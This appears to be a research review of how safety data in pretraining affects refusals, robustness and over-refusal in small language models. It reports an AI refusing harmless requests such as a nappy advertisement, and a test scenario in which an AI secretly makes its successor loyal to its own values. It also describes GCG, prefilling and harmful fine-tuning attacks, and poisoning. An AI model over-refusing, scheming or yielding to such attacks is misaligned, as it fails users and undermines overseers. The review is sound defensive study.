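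Both teams used a chat format only in post-training, where they combined UltraChat with two safety data sets from the Allen Institute for AI. Those safety sets also contain refusals, so it is hard to tell how much of the finished assistant's refusal behavior comes from the plain-text dialogues and how much from post-training. A useful experiment would be to teach the chat template with only harmless conversations and then test whether the refusals from pretraining carry over.

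### Harmless requests that look harmful

Every dialogue in RefuseWeb should end in a refusal, because the prompt requires one. A model that saw no other dialogues could reduce its loss by learning to refuse every request. SYNTH includes unanswerable questions to prevent the opposite habit of always answering. The equivalent fix for RefuseWeb would be to pair each harmful request with a similar harmless one that gets a helpful answer.

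In the constructed example, the harmless request paired with the scam request could be "Write an email from our delivery company telling a customer that £2 is due for redelivery." The two requests share most of their words, but here the parcel exists and the sender is the company, so the assistant would write the email. A model would have to use the difference in intent to predict both replies correctly, because the shared words would not distinguish the two cases.

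The pretraining mixture of Maini and colleagues has a partial substitute in SafeWeb, where some pages are rewritten as conversations between friends, or between a parent and a child, that answer sensitive questions. In one published example, a child asks about an old postcard of a lynching, and a parent explains what happened and why people did it. These conversations come from milder pages than the refusals do, so a model can learn to discuss a painful subject in one case and decline a harmful request in the other. But they don't contrast two requests with nearly the same wording, and that similarity causes the balloon mistake.

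Neither Maini and colleagues nor Sam and colleagues compared models trained with and without such pairs. Kim and Kim tested their models on similar requests but did not add matched pairs to the training data. Their results suggest that pairs would be most useful when refusals begin with a stock statement, because models trained on such refusals made the most mistakes on harmless requests.

### The size of the data sets

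The abstract of the April 2025 preprint puts the synthetic safety data at 100 billion tokens, while its related work section mentions 300 billion. SafeWeb alone contains more than 100 billion. The preprint gives no separate token counts or mixture shares for RefuseWeb and Moral Education. Developers can download both sets and count the tokens, but the counts don't show how often each set was used in training.

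The model card for locuslab's released base model, *safelm 1.7b*, lists 600 billion training tokens, in batches of 1,024 sequences with 2,048 tokens each. That is roughly 286,000 updates of about 2.1 million tokens. If SafeWeb appeared once in full, it would make up about a sixth of the training tokens.

Refusal dialogues are short, so even a large number of them makes up a small share of the training data. One million dialogues of 200 tokens each, used once, would contain 200 million tokens, or 0.03% of a 600-billion-token run. Spread evenly, that is about 700 tokens, or three to four dialogues, in each update of 2.1 million tokens. Ten million dialogues would make up only 0.3% of the run.

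The supply of suitable pages limits how many dialogues this method can produce. Once every page with a score of 4 or 5 has a dialogue, the developer can repeat the dialogues, write several for each page, or include pages that scored 3. Repetition adds no new requests, and several dialogues from one page will probably resemble each other. Including the milder pages would add variety, but more of them cover topics that a person might reasonably want to discuss, so more of the dialogues would contain refusals of requests that deserve an answer.

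## Do refusal dialogues in pretraining make models safer?

In the main experiment on this question, Maini and colleagues tested assistants with 1.7 billion parameters that had gone through safety training and then extra training on school mathematics. The attack success rate was 25.1% for assistants with refusal dialogues in their pretraining corpus and 33.6% for those without. Before the extra training, all the models they compared refused nearly every harmful request. The dialogues therefore seem to help a model keep refusing after later changes, but the experiment doesn't show that they have to be in the pretraining corpus to have this effect.

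### Testing before and after fine-tuning

Maini and colleagues trained their models with the SmolLM2 recipe on educational web pages, programming forums, mathematical pages and synthetic textbooks. They tested the models after pretraining, after SFT, and after further fine-tuning on GSM8K mathematics problems.

To test the base models, Maini and colleagues turned existing harmful requests into openings for the models to continue. For example, a request to write a scam message might become "To make a fake parcel notice convincing, start by". A second model judged whether the continuation was harmful. The attack success rate was 44% with standard pretraining and 11% with safety pretraining.

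The judge is told to count only clear and substantial harm, so a continuation that wanders off the subject or makes no sense passes as safe. Small models produce many such continuations, so the 11% doesn't mean that the model declined the other 89% of the prompts.

The 44% is also hard to generalise. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on their own 1.7-billion-parameter base model, pretrained without added safety data, and got 9.89%, slightly lower than the safety-pretrained model in the original study. The judge instructions they publish for their other attack tests count even vague or partial answers as harmful, so the gap probably isn't due to a judge that counts fewer answers as harmful. Their model trained on 100 billion tokens instead of 600 billion, and only on the educational web pages in FineWeb-Edu. Either difference might matter, as might the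 way they sampled the continuations. The drop from 44% to 11% is informative because both figures come from the same study, but neither is a reliable benchmark for other base models.

Maini and colleagues fine-tuned their models on an SFT mixture in which roughly 10% of the data taught refusal. Afterwards, all the models had attack success rates near zero on four sets of harmful requests, including HarmBench and AdvBench. This is a common result. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports, citing earlier work, that a model often responds safely to about 95% of harmful prompts when about 5% of its SFT data are refusals.

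The models diverged after the GSM8K stage. Every GSM8K example is a question followed by a full solution, so this stage trains a model to answer and includes no refusals. The attack success rate of the model with ordinary pretraining nearly quadrupled to 38.8%, which implies that it was about 10% beforehand.

### What each kind of data added

Maini and colleagues built up the pretraining mixture in steps and measured the attack success rate after GSM8K each time.

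| Pretraining data | Attack success rate | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web data | 38.8% | |
| Only pages with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| Rewritten versions of milder pages added | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| Moral-education articles added | 20.0% | −5.1 |

Adding the dialogues cut the remaining harmful responses by about a quarter. The rewritten pages reduced them more, but even a model trained on the full mixture still complied with one in five harmful requests after further training on harmless data.

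These figures depend on the order in which the data was added. Suppose rewritten pages and refusal dialogues would each prevent the same 10 harmful responses out of 100. Whichever was added first would get credit for all 10, and the other would appear useless. The 8.5 points therefore measure what the dialogues add to a corpus that has the rewritten pages but not yet the articles. A developer who wants to add RefuseWeb to ordinary web text, the cheapest option, can't tell from this experiment how much it would help. Training one model on raw data plus the dialogues, and another on everything except the dialogues, would give a range for the dialogues' effect.

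Chance could also account for part of the differences. The model card for the released assistant, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, lists a single random seed, and Maini and colleagues don't describe repeating any pretraining runs. If the tests contained, hypothetically, 500 prompts in total, sampling error alone would give the 8.5-point drop a margin of about 6 points either way, and the 5.1-point drop a margin about as large as the drop itself. Differences between training runs would widen these margins.

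### Why the safest pages did worse

Training only on pages with a score of 0 raised the attack success rate by 5 points. Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. A 5-point rise in one run is weak evidence by itself, but the follow-up by Sam and colleagues gives some support. Among their base models, the one pretrained only on safe data was the least safe under ordinary sampling. However, all their other models had received safety data, and none was trained on raw web text. The result therefore confirms that safe pages alone are worse than safe pages plus safety data, but not that they are worse than an unfiltered corpus.

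Li, Tang and colleagues offer a different explanation, that a model can work out harmful answers from harmless facts. They built a small artificial world of drugs and their effects to control everything the models read. In that world, a sentence such as "drug B leads to heart failure" counts as harmless because patients need to know about side effects, but the reverse, telling someone which drug will cause heart failure, counts as harmful.

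The researchers removed every harmful sentence of this kind, pretrained a 135-million-parameter model on the rest, and taught it to refuse harmful questions. The model refused direct harmful questions, but it had learned to reverse the facts. It named the right drug in up to 30.6% of cases when the researchers supplied the first word of the response, and in 43.2% after harmless fine-tuning. Removing every mention of a harmful outcome brought both figures close to zero but lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

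Rewriting the harmful sentences to describe the outcome as dangerous did worse than deleting them, with rates of 43.0% and 62.0%, but in the experiment on real web pages, rewriting helped most. The artificial world may be a harder test of rewriting because its harmful content consists of single facts, which stay in the text when a warning is added. A web page can get a high harm score without containing any such facts.

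The same distinction matters for filtering. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out specific dangerous knowledge, whereas keeping only pages with a score of 0 also removes text that is merely unsuitable for a general audience. This broader filter did not make models refuse more often, but that result is not evidence against removing dangerous knowledge.

### Harmfulness tags and SafeBeam

Maini and colleagues report a reduction from 38.8% to 8.4% in the abstract of their peer-reviewed version (NeurIPS 2025). The added texts account for the drop to 20.0%, and the further drop also required harmfulness tags and a decoding method called SafeBeam.

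A harmfulness tag is a special token that means "potentially unsafe content". Maini and colleagues inserted tags equal to 5% of the page's length at random positions in pages that scored as unsafe, and none in safe pages. A model trained on these pages learns to expect the tag wherever the text is harmful. They also tried 3% and 10%, but 5% gave the lowest attack success rate.

SafeBeam uses that expectation as a warning while the model writes. It modifies beam search, a decoding method that keeps several candidate texts and extends each of them by one token at a time. At every step, SafeBeam does the following:

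1. It extends each candidate with several likely next tokens.
2. For each extended text, it computes the probability that the harmfulness tag would come next.
3. It discards the half of the texts with the highest probability of a tag.
4. It keeps the most probable of the remaining texts and repeats the process.

This takes more computation than ordinary decoding because the model has to look one token ahead for every extended text. SafeBeam always discards half of the texts, so if all of them are harmful, it continues with the ones that look least harmful.

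The 8.4% therefore applies only when the model is run with SafeBeam. A company that hosts the model can enforce SafeBeam, but anyone who downloads the weights can switch to ordinary decoding. SafeBeam also does not protect well against deliberate tampering. When Li, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned SafeLM, the released safety-pretrained assistant, on harmful requests with harmful answers, its attack success rate rose above 75% with ordinary decoding and still exceeded 60% with SafeBeam.

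### Effects on general ability

The safety data had no visible effect on average capability. Maini and colleagues report average scores on nine standard benchmarks of 42.8% for raw data, 42.7% for safe pages only, 43.5% with rewritten pages, and 42.9% with refusals and moral education as well.

All four models scored close to chance on two of the nine benchmarks, so those two could hardly have shown a drop in ability. Scores were between 27% and 29% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and between 18% and 21% on CommonsenseQA, where guessing gives 20%. Scores on TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, fell from 35.2% with raw data to 33.3% with the full mixture.

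GSM8K shows the largest relative change. The score was 7.0% with raw data and 7.7% with rewritten pages, then fell to 4.7% when the dialogues and articles were added, a relative drop of about 40%. Such a drop would be plausible, since dialogues and ethics articles contain little arithmetic and take up space in the corpus.

But the drop did not recur when Sam and colleagues used the same data sets. Their model with safety data from the beginning scored 7.4% on GSM8K, the highest of the four they trained, while the one trained only on safe pages scored 4.9%. Models of this size solve so few of the problems that their scores are weak evidence of mathematical ability. TriviaQA scores also differ widely between the two studies, with the model given safety data from the start scoring 12.7% in the later study, so scores are comparable only within each study.

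### Refusing harmless requests

The preprint by Maini and colleagues is inconsistent about whether safety pretraining increases over-refusal. Its introduction reports a modest increase, its results show no apparent increase, and a figure caption describes the safety-pretrained model as more helpful on harmless requests that look harmful.

The 300 test requests came from PHTest, and GPT-4o-mini classified each response as helpful, compliant but unhelpful, partly refused, or fully refused. A response that only offers an alternative counts as a full refusal, which is a strict standard for a model trained on text that recommends offering them. With 300 requests, a refusal rate of 10% has a margin of error of more than 3 points either way. A modest increase in over-refusal could easily go unnoticed, so we can't tell from these figures which of the two passages is right.

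The outside test by Li, Tang and colleagues was less favourable. They compared SafeLM with their own standard model, which had ordinary pretraining and safety SFT.

| Test | SafeLM | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six knowledge and common-sense tests | 51.7% | 47.6% |
| Helpful responses to 300 everyday requests | 88.7% | 93.7% |
| Responses a judge preferred to a fixed reference | 38.0% | 23.3% |
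| IFEval, strict scoring | 13.1% | 27.4% |

IFEval checks whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a ban on commas. Li, Tang and colleagues attribute SafeLM's low score to "severe overrefusal". In one of their two examples, SafeLM refuses to write a Japanese travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare, without commas, on the grounds that the style is not "culturally appropriate" for a trip to Japan. In the other, it refuses to write an advertisement for nappies on the grounds that it can't help to promote children's products.

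Over-refusal probably doesn't explain the whole IFEval gap. SafeLM gave an unhelpful response to 34 of the 300 everyday requests, compared with 19 for the standard model. That difference is too small to halve the IFEval score, unless IFEval's requests provoke refusals far more often. The models' SFT data also differed. The standard model trained on Tulu 3, which includes examples written to teach the kind of constraint that IFEval checks, while SafeLM's general conversations came from UltraChat. And SafeLM did better in the direct comparison of response quality, perhaps because it had trained on six times as much text.

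SFT may also cause many of the refusals. Both of SafeLM's published refusals open with "I'm sorry, but I", whereas the instructions for RefuseWeb call for acknowledging the request first. Sam and colleagues gave all their models the same SFT, yet the ones with early safety data complied slightly more often with ordinary requests. If refusal dialogues in pretraining were the main cause of over-refusal, those models should have complied less often. A cleaner test would be to give a raw-data model exactly the same SFT as SafeLM and count its refusals of harmless requests.

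### Would the same dialogues work in SFT?

In the study by Maini and colleagues, adding RefuseWeb dialogues to pretraining improved on ordinary safety SFT, but it also increased the number of refusals the model saw. The study did not test a model with ordinary pretraining that got the same dialogues during SFT, so the improvement could come from the extra dialogues rather than from when the model saw them.

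Maini and colleagues did run a comparison of this kind for harmfulness tags. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the attack success rate was about 8% when the tags had been present from pretraining, and about 30% when they appeared only in SFT, after standard pretraining. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning can't replace pretraining.

The comparison doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The model with tags in pretraining probably also had the rewritten pages, dialogues and articles, because its 8% matches the headline result. The other model had standard pretraining. Without tags, the rate was 20.0% with the added texts and 38.8% with standard pretraining, a difference of 18.8 points, so the added texts could account for most of the 22-point gap. Compared with the same corpus without tags, tags lowered the rate by about 12 points in pretraining and about 9 points in SFT, a much smaller advantage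 for pretraining.

Li, Tang and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment with a different kind of safety data. They split each document into pieces of up to 100 words and added a short verdict after each one, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category. The text ends after an unsafe verdict. They called these verdicts safety reflections and put them in pretraining, SFT, both or neither.

The models then faced two kinds of attack. In a GCG attack, a program searches for a string of odd-looking words that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model comply. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first 20 characters of a compliant answer and the model continues from there. The table shows how often the models complied.

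| Safety reflections | GCG, DirectHarm4 requests | GCG, AdvBench requests | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 21.2% | 35.7% | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 22.4% | 60.2% | 65.5% |
| SFT only | 4.9% | 7.4% | 17.7% |
| Both stages | 2.9% | 1.6% | 7.5% |

Most of the safety gain came from the reflections in SFT. Reflections in pretraining alone gave no protection once ordinary SFT had taught the model a format without them, and the rate on AdvBench was considerably higher than with no reflections at all. Reflections in both stages gave lower rates than reflections in SFT alone, and the rates were less than half as high in two of the three tests.

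Refusal dialogues may behave differently from reflections. Ordinary SFT examples don't contain reflections, so training on them teaches the model to stop writing reflections. Ordinary safety SFT does contain refusals, so it could reinforce what a model learned from RefuseWeb. The effects of refusal dialogues would then be more likely than those of reflections to survive standard SFT, but the dialogues would also be easier to replace with more SFT data.

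Pretraining on reflections mattered more when someone tried to remove the safety training. When Li, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on harmful examples, reflections learned only in SFT soon disappeared, while those learned in both pretraining and SFT lasted longer. Both versions stayed safe after harmless fine-tuning on GSM8K. However, the researchers had mixed about 30 of the original SFT examples into each fine-tuning set and changed the chat template to prompt a reflection. Without these measures, even the model trained on reflections in both stages complied with 20.8% of harmful requests after GSM8K and 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning. A company that controls fine-tuning can use these measures, but a developer that releases a model openly can't make others use them.

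The advantage of pretraining may also shrink as models grow. Li, Tang and colleagues trained models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, and those with reflections in both pretraining and SFT were the most robust at every size. But models with reflections only in SFT became much better at recognising unsafe text as they grew. Maini and colleagues tested refusal dialogues only at 1.7 billion parameters, so a modest SFT set might teach a larger model what their models could learn only with pretraining.

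Because locuslab released checkpoints for the successive steps of the data mixture, other researchers can investigate some of this without training new models. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025) uses these checkpoints and suggests that teaching a model only explicit refusals may concentrate safety in a part of its internal representations that is easy to alter.

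## How much dialogue data is enough?

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, got a pretrained model to refuse about 80% of harmful requests by fine-tuning it on 1,000 ordinary examples and 100 refusals. Refusals made up 9% of that set. At 200 tokens each, the same refusals would make up 0.000002% of a trillion-token pretraining run. Whether they would still have an effect depends on whether a model responds to the number of examples or to their share of the training data.

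### Share, count and repetition

A developer can measure the dose of dialogue data as a share of the training tokens, a number of different examples, or a number of repetitions of each example. If n different dialogues with an average length of ℓ tokens each appear r times in a run of D tokens, the share is

s = n × r × ℓ / D

Suppose a developer has 5 million refusal dialogues of 200 tokens each, a billion tokens in all. The table shows what happens as the training run gets longer.

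| Training tokens | Share if each dialogue appears once | Different dialogues needed for a 1% share | Repetitions needed for 1% with the original 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 1% | 5 million | 1 |
| 1 trillion | 0.1% | 50 million | 10 |
| 10 trillion | 0.01% | 500 million | 100 |

Published shares are therefore hard to apply to other models. Li and colleagues tested 7% instruction data for Index-1.9B, and Li, Tang and colleagues used a 0.55% share of safety reflections. To get the same effect with a much larger corpus, a developer would have to produce far more data if the share matters, but could use the original data set if the number of examples matters.

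*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether a fixed quantity of data is enough as the corpus grows. It cites Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that attackers need a nearly constant number of poisoned samples regardless of corpus size. Poisoning attacks often tie a behaviour to a rare trigger phrase that hardly any other text in the corpus contains. Refusals may be different, because harmful requests share most of their wording with ordinary questions that people do answer, so a larger corpus also contains more examples that teach the opposite response.

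### Half a billion tokens at two concentrations

Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. In both phases, they added synthetic documents about AI systems, such as news articles, research papers and film plots, amounting to about 1% of the data. The aligned documents describe an AI acting well in a high-stakes situation and explain why it avoided the alternative. Because they are not refusal dialogues, they don't directly train a model to decline a user's request.

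The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The misalignment score is how often the model chooses the bad option. With the aligned documents, the score fell from 45% to 9% on 2,671 questions based on articles.

Those questions had also been the starting point for the documents. Each question had about 2,800 aligned documents describing similar scenarios, or roughly 7.5 million in total. Even if no document appeared twice, the training data described every scenario thousands of times in different words. But the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions, since the score also fell from 40% to 6% on 1,503 questions based on textbooks, for which Tice and colleagues had generated no documents.

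In further runs, they added the documents only in mid-training, or only in an extra billion tokens of training at the end. The table gives scores on the article-based questions. The post-trained models had been through supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and answered without a system prompt.

| When the model saw the aligned documents | Tokens of documents | Share of the phase | Base model | After post-training |
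|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0% | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Throughout pretraining and mid-training | 5.5 billion | About 1% | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Mid-training only | 0.5 billion | About 1% | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Extra billion tokens at the end | 0.5 billion | 50% | 0.9% | 15.2% |

The same half billion tokens worked better at a 50% share than at 1%, both before and after post-training. This suggests that the number of documents isn't all that matters. However, the concentrated documents also came later, which could explain the advantage.

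Using 11 times as many documents, spread over the whole run, helped little more than the concentrated dose at the end. The base model did worse, and the post-trained model was only 2 points better, little more than one standard error. When a system prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, they scored 9.3% and 9.4%. The larger dose may also have reduced general ability more. The average on seven capability benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% with documents throughout, and to 47% with either of the smaller doses. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

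Even half a billion tokens may have been more than necessary. Tice and colleagues tested their models after every 8.4 billion tokens of mid-training, about 84 million of which were synthetic documents, and found that scores typically reached their final level early. But some of the early change may come from learning the format of the test, because the mid-training mixture also contained a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions meant to teach it.

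More data can have a weaker effect. Tice and colleagues also trained models on documents about AIs that behave badly. Half a billion tokens of these raised the base model's misalignment score to 67% when added in mid-training and to 74% when added at the end. With 5.5 billion tokens throughout training, the score was only 51%. After post-training, that model scored 27%, compared with 35% for the model without added documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to remove in post-training, but they have no clear explanation for the pattern.

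Token counts also don't reflect large differences in content. In one run, the team used 881 million tokens of fiction with friendly AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion. The fiction had more tokens than the shorter documents about high-stakes decisions but helped much less. It consisted of only 5,219 texts, averaging about 169,000 tokens each, and most of each text was about something other than how an AI should behave. Refusal dialogues are short and nearly all about the refusal, so they should need fewer tokens than novels to have the same effect, but these results don't show how many dialogues are enough.

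### Documents compared with question-answer pairs

Two data sets with the same number of examples can have very different effects. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct more compassionate towards animals. They trained one copy on about 2,500 documents, many in the style of institutional reports, and another on about 2,500 questions with compassionate answers. They tested both on ANIMA, their own set of 26 questions about animal welfare, with another language model as the judge. The copy trained on documents scored 76.8%, and the one trained on question-answer pairs scored 40.4%.

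The documents supplied 5.12 million tokens of training signal, 27 times the 0.19 million from the question-answer pairs, because the answers were short and loss masking excluded the questions. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also give a figure of 3 million tokens for the documents, which is still 16 times the question-answer total. The higher figure may be the maximum that the training sequences could hold rather than an actual count, since it is exactly 2,500 times 2,048.

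This experiment can't show whether documents teach a value better than dialogue does. To find out, Brazilek and Tidmarsh would have to cut the documents to 0.19 million tokens or generate tens of thousands more question-answer pairs. They acknowledge the problem and describe the result as a comparison of two complete training methods.

The advantage also disappeared with further training. After 2,500 ordinary instruction examples, the scores were 47.9% for documents and 41.7% for pairs. After 5,000, they were 52.2% and 51.7%, and the difference was no longer significant. The model trained on pairs improved by 11 points during this stage, although the new examples had nothing to do with animals. ANIMA probably measures both how much a model considers animals and how well it answers questions. In a separate test, generic fine-tuning alone raised a base model's score from 10% to between 17%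 and 20%.

Repetition could also have contributed. Brazilek and Tidmarsh deliberately repeated phrases such as "welfare considerations" across many subjects, hoping to strengthen the association. They report that the documents had less varied wording than the pairs, but longer data sets usually score as less varied on their measures because common words and phrases recur. They did not train a model on documents with the same content but more varied wording.

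The result also depended on which model generated the documents. With identical templates, documents from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to an ANIMA score of 46.7%, compared with 37.3% for documents from Grok-4-Fast. Brazilek and Tidmarsh ran each condition only once, but the 9-point gap suggests that an amount of data that is enough from one generator may be too little from another.

### What a pretrained model can already do

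A small amount of dialogue data could be enough if the model has already learned most of the behaviour from ordinary text. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* by fine-tuning base models on 1,030 responses with the instructions deleted. The training showed the models what good answers look like, but not which answer belongs to which request.

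The models followed instructions anyway. A judge preferred the responses of Llama-2-7B tuned this way to those of the same model tuned on complete pairs 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The untuned base model won only 2.4% of its comparisons. Results were almost the same for OLMo-7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI, which won 43.7% after tuning and 4.7% before. Its developers did not intentionally include instruction data in its pretraining corpus, although any web corpus contains forum questions with answers, and a recent one may contain chatbot transcripts.

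Hewitt and colleagues also measured how often a model gives the right response to an instruction a higher probability than a response to a different one. Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time before tuning and 77.4% after ordinary instruction tuning. Given a request for a tiramisu recipe, a base model may well assign a higher probability to a tiramisu recipe than to a packing list. But it may assign a higher probability still to a second request, such as one for a cake recipe, so it never writes the answer.

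Very small changes can overcome this. After fine-tuning only on poems, Llama-2-7B also wrote recipes and biographies on request, and won 23.7% of its comparisons with the instruction-tuned version. Hewitt and colleagues got a similar win rate, 24.4%, without fine-tuning. They combined the base model with three handwritten rules, which gradually raise the probability of ending the text, discourage repetition, and change the probabilities of 15 words.

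A little dialogue in pretraining may therefore reveal a skill the model has learned from the rest of the corpus, rather than create a new one. Other data can reveal the same skill just as easily. If training on poems can make a base model answer recipe requests, it is less surprising that training on school mathematics made assistants answer harmful requests again in Maini and colleagues' experiments.

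### A hundred refusals or five hundred

An and colleagues used the same method, called response tuning, to test refusals. They took 1,000 responses from one of three general instruction sets and added 0, 100, 200 or 500 refusals that explained why the request was unsafe. For comparison, they trained models on the same responses paired with their requests. The table shows the refusal rates of Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the three general sets. The harmful requests come from four benchmarks, and the harmless ones are XSTest questions that sound dangerous.

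| Refusals added | Harmful, trained with requests | Harmless, trained with requests | Harmful, responses only | Harmless, responses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 7% | 40% | 11% |
| 100 | 80% | 17% | 55% | 18% |
| 200 | 86% | 18% | 69% | 22% |
| 500 | 87% | 22% | 73% | 25% |

When the training data included the requests, most of the benefit came from the first 100 refusals. Increasing the number to 500 raised correct refusals by 7 points and false refusals by 5. Without the requests, even 500 refusals had less effect than 100 with them.

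Still, the refusal rate rose from 40% to 73% in a model that had seen no harmful requests in fine-tuning, so the model must already have had some ability to tell harmful requests from others. The 40% rate without any added refusals is harder to interpret. The judge counts a response as a refusal if it doesn't try to provide what the user asked for, so an evasive or irrelevant response could count. Llama 3.1's pretraining corpus, which Meta hasn't published, could also contain refusals.

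This is a dose-response curve for refusals, but it comes from fine-tuning, with each example repeated ten times. The number of refusals in the training data rose along with their share, which went from 9% to 17% to 33%, so the curve doesn't show whether the number or the share affected the model. A pretraining corpus would need billions of tokens of refusals to reach even 9%.

### From no dialogue to nothing but dialogue

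Making a model larger is a poor substitute for training it on conversations. *The Oracle Has Spoken* (Chen, Babkin et al., 2025) compared five Pythia models, which differ in size but were trained on the same text in the same order. GPT-4 scored how well each model recognised what a user wanted. Without fine-tuning, the 160-million-parameter model scored 1.00 and the 6.9-billion-parameter model scored 1.75. After fine-tuning on 10,000 conversations, they scored 1.65 and 7.56.

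The same number of conversations therefore helped the large model about nine times as much as the small one. If fine-tuning mostly brings out what a model learned in pretraining, we would expect this, since a large model has learned more. An amount of dialogue data that has little effect in a small test model might therefore have a greater effect in a large one.

Chen and colleagues meant to measure several separate conversational skills, including taking turns and keeping track of what words refer to. GPT-4's scores for these skills correlated with one another at about 0.9 or higher, so they may amount to a single rating of overall quality. The test conversations also came from the same collections as the training data, which favours models that have learned the style of those collections.

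At the other extreme, in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on dialogue alone. BabyLM is a research competition to train language models on roughly as much language as a child hears. The team trained a model with 135 million parameters on transcripts of conversations between children and their caregivers, cut into groups of three consecutive turns. The transcripts contained 10 million words, repeated ten times in training, which is a tiny amount of data by the standards of pretraining.

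The model became slightly better at dialogue and much worse at most other things:

| Test | Dialogue only | Baseline model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a child's real reply over a random one | 64.3% | 58.1% |
| Choosing the grammatical sentence of a pair (BLiMP) | 56.1% | 72.2% |
| Language understanding after fine-tuning (GLUE) | 51.8% | 67.9% |

Guessing would give 50% on the first two tests. Pretraining entirely on dialogue raised the first score by just 6 points over the baseline. Padovani and colleagues then used preference training on 18,000 pairs of real and random replies, which targeted the task directly and added another 4 points, bringing the score to 68.4%. The pairs contained about 245,000 tokens, a small fraction of the pretraining text.

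Conversations with small children contain many fragments and few explanations, so a corpus of assistant dialogues would probably teach more grammar and facts. But every token of dialogue would still replace other text, and the model needs that text to learn what to talk about.

### How to measure the dose for refusals

Kodama and Oda's experiments give part of the curve relating the amount of instruction data in continued pretraining to its effect. For refusals in pretraining, Maini and colleagues give only two points, one model without RefuseWeb and one with it. To get a full curve, a developer would have to test several amounts and vary share, count and repetition separately.

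A group of runs in the final phase of training could do this. All of them would start from the same checkpoint and use refusal dialogues of 200 tokens:

| Length of the final phase | Different dialogues | Times each appears | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 100,000 | 1 | 2% |
| 10 billion tokens | 100,000 | 1 | 0.2% |
| 10 billion tokens | 1 million | 1 | 2% |
| 10 billion tokens | 100,000 | 10 | 2% |

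If only the number of dialogues matters, 100,000 should work equally well in the short and long phases. The long phase should instead need a million to match 100,000 in the short phase if only their share of the training data matters. Comparing a million different dialogues with 100,000 repeated ten times would show how much variety helps. Repeating all these runs with ten times fewer and ten times more dialogues would show how the results change with the number of dialogues.

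Each length would also need a run without refusals, because a longer phase changes the model in other ways. The rest of the mixture should include the same proportion of harmless requests with helpful answers in every run, so that adding refusals doesn't reduce the number of examples of compliance. Every model would then get the same fine-tuning. The team would measure refusals of harmful and harmless requests before fine-tuning, after it, and again after training on school mathematics.

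A well-funded academic group could afford the experiment. Tice and colleagues estimate that training one of their models from scratch, including post-training, costs about $35,000. Pretraining one model takes 550 billion tokens, about as many as 50 final phases of 10 billion tokens each.

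## Should safety data come early, midway or late?

The best time to add safety data seems to depend on what the data is meant to teach. In most tests of whether a model complies with harmful requests under ordinary sampling, starting the data partway through pretraining, or only in the last tenth, worked at least as well as including it from the start. But only an early start clearly changed which actions a model preferred in moral dilemmas. The evidence comes from Sam and colleagues, who varied when Maini and colleagues' data sets entered training, and from *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), which tests short first-person comments on web pages.

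### What an early or late start might change

A model builds on what it already knows, so safety data at the start of pretraining could affect how it learns from all later data. Starting early also lets developers mix safety data throughout the whole corpus. In the experiments with music text, early exposure made a model's knowledge harder to erase.

When training ends, the model has seen late data recently, and developers can change that data without repeating as much training. Suppose a developer decides after pretraining that its model should answer more questions about medicines. If the refusals are only in the annealing mixture, the developer can edit them and repeat annealing from a saved checkpoint, but if they are spread through the corpus, it has to repeat the whole run. For a model with 3 billion parameters, Minder and colleagues needed about 6,300 processor-hours for a full run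 and 1,900 for a late safety stage, which they could have shortened by packing the data more tightly. But generating the safety texts took another 13,000 processor-hours, about twice as much as pretraining the model. A developer who has to rewrite all the texts must repeat that computation whether they are used early or late.

Waiting a little before adding safety data may also help. Sam and colleagues suggest that very early safety data may interfere with learning basic language and leave the model with shallow rules of thumb. A model that already understands most sentences might learn from the meaning of the same data.

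### Starting at 0%, 20% or 60%

Sam and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They added the safety data at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until they added it, a model trained only on pages classed as safe. This data consisted of rewritten pages, refusal dialogues and moral-education articles. One set of runs also included the harmfulness tags that SafeBeam uses to discard risky text.

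The team tested the models at the same three stages as Maini and colleagues did. With ordinary sampling, a model chose each token from the ten most probable. The table shows which starting points gave the safest results.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model continuing harmful openings | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Assistant after SFT | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Assistant after GSM8K | 20%; accounts of 0% and 60% differ | 0% |
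| GCG attack | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

Most of these results appear only in charts, without exact values, so the size of the differences is uncertain. The shaded ranges show how much the results varied between five samples from the same model, not how much they might vary between training runs. Each run took about a week on 32 H100 processors, so repeating it would be expensive.

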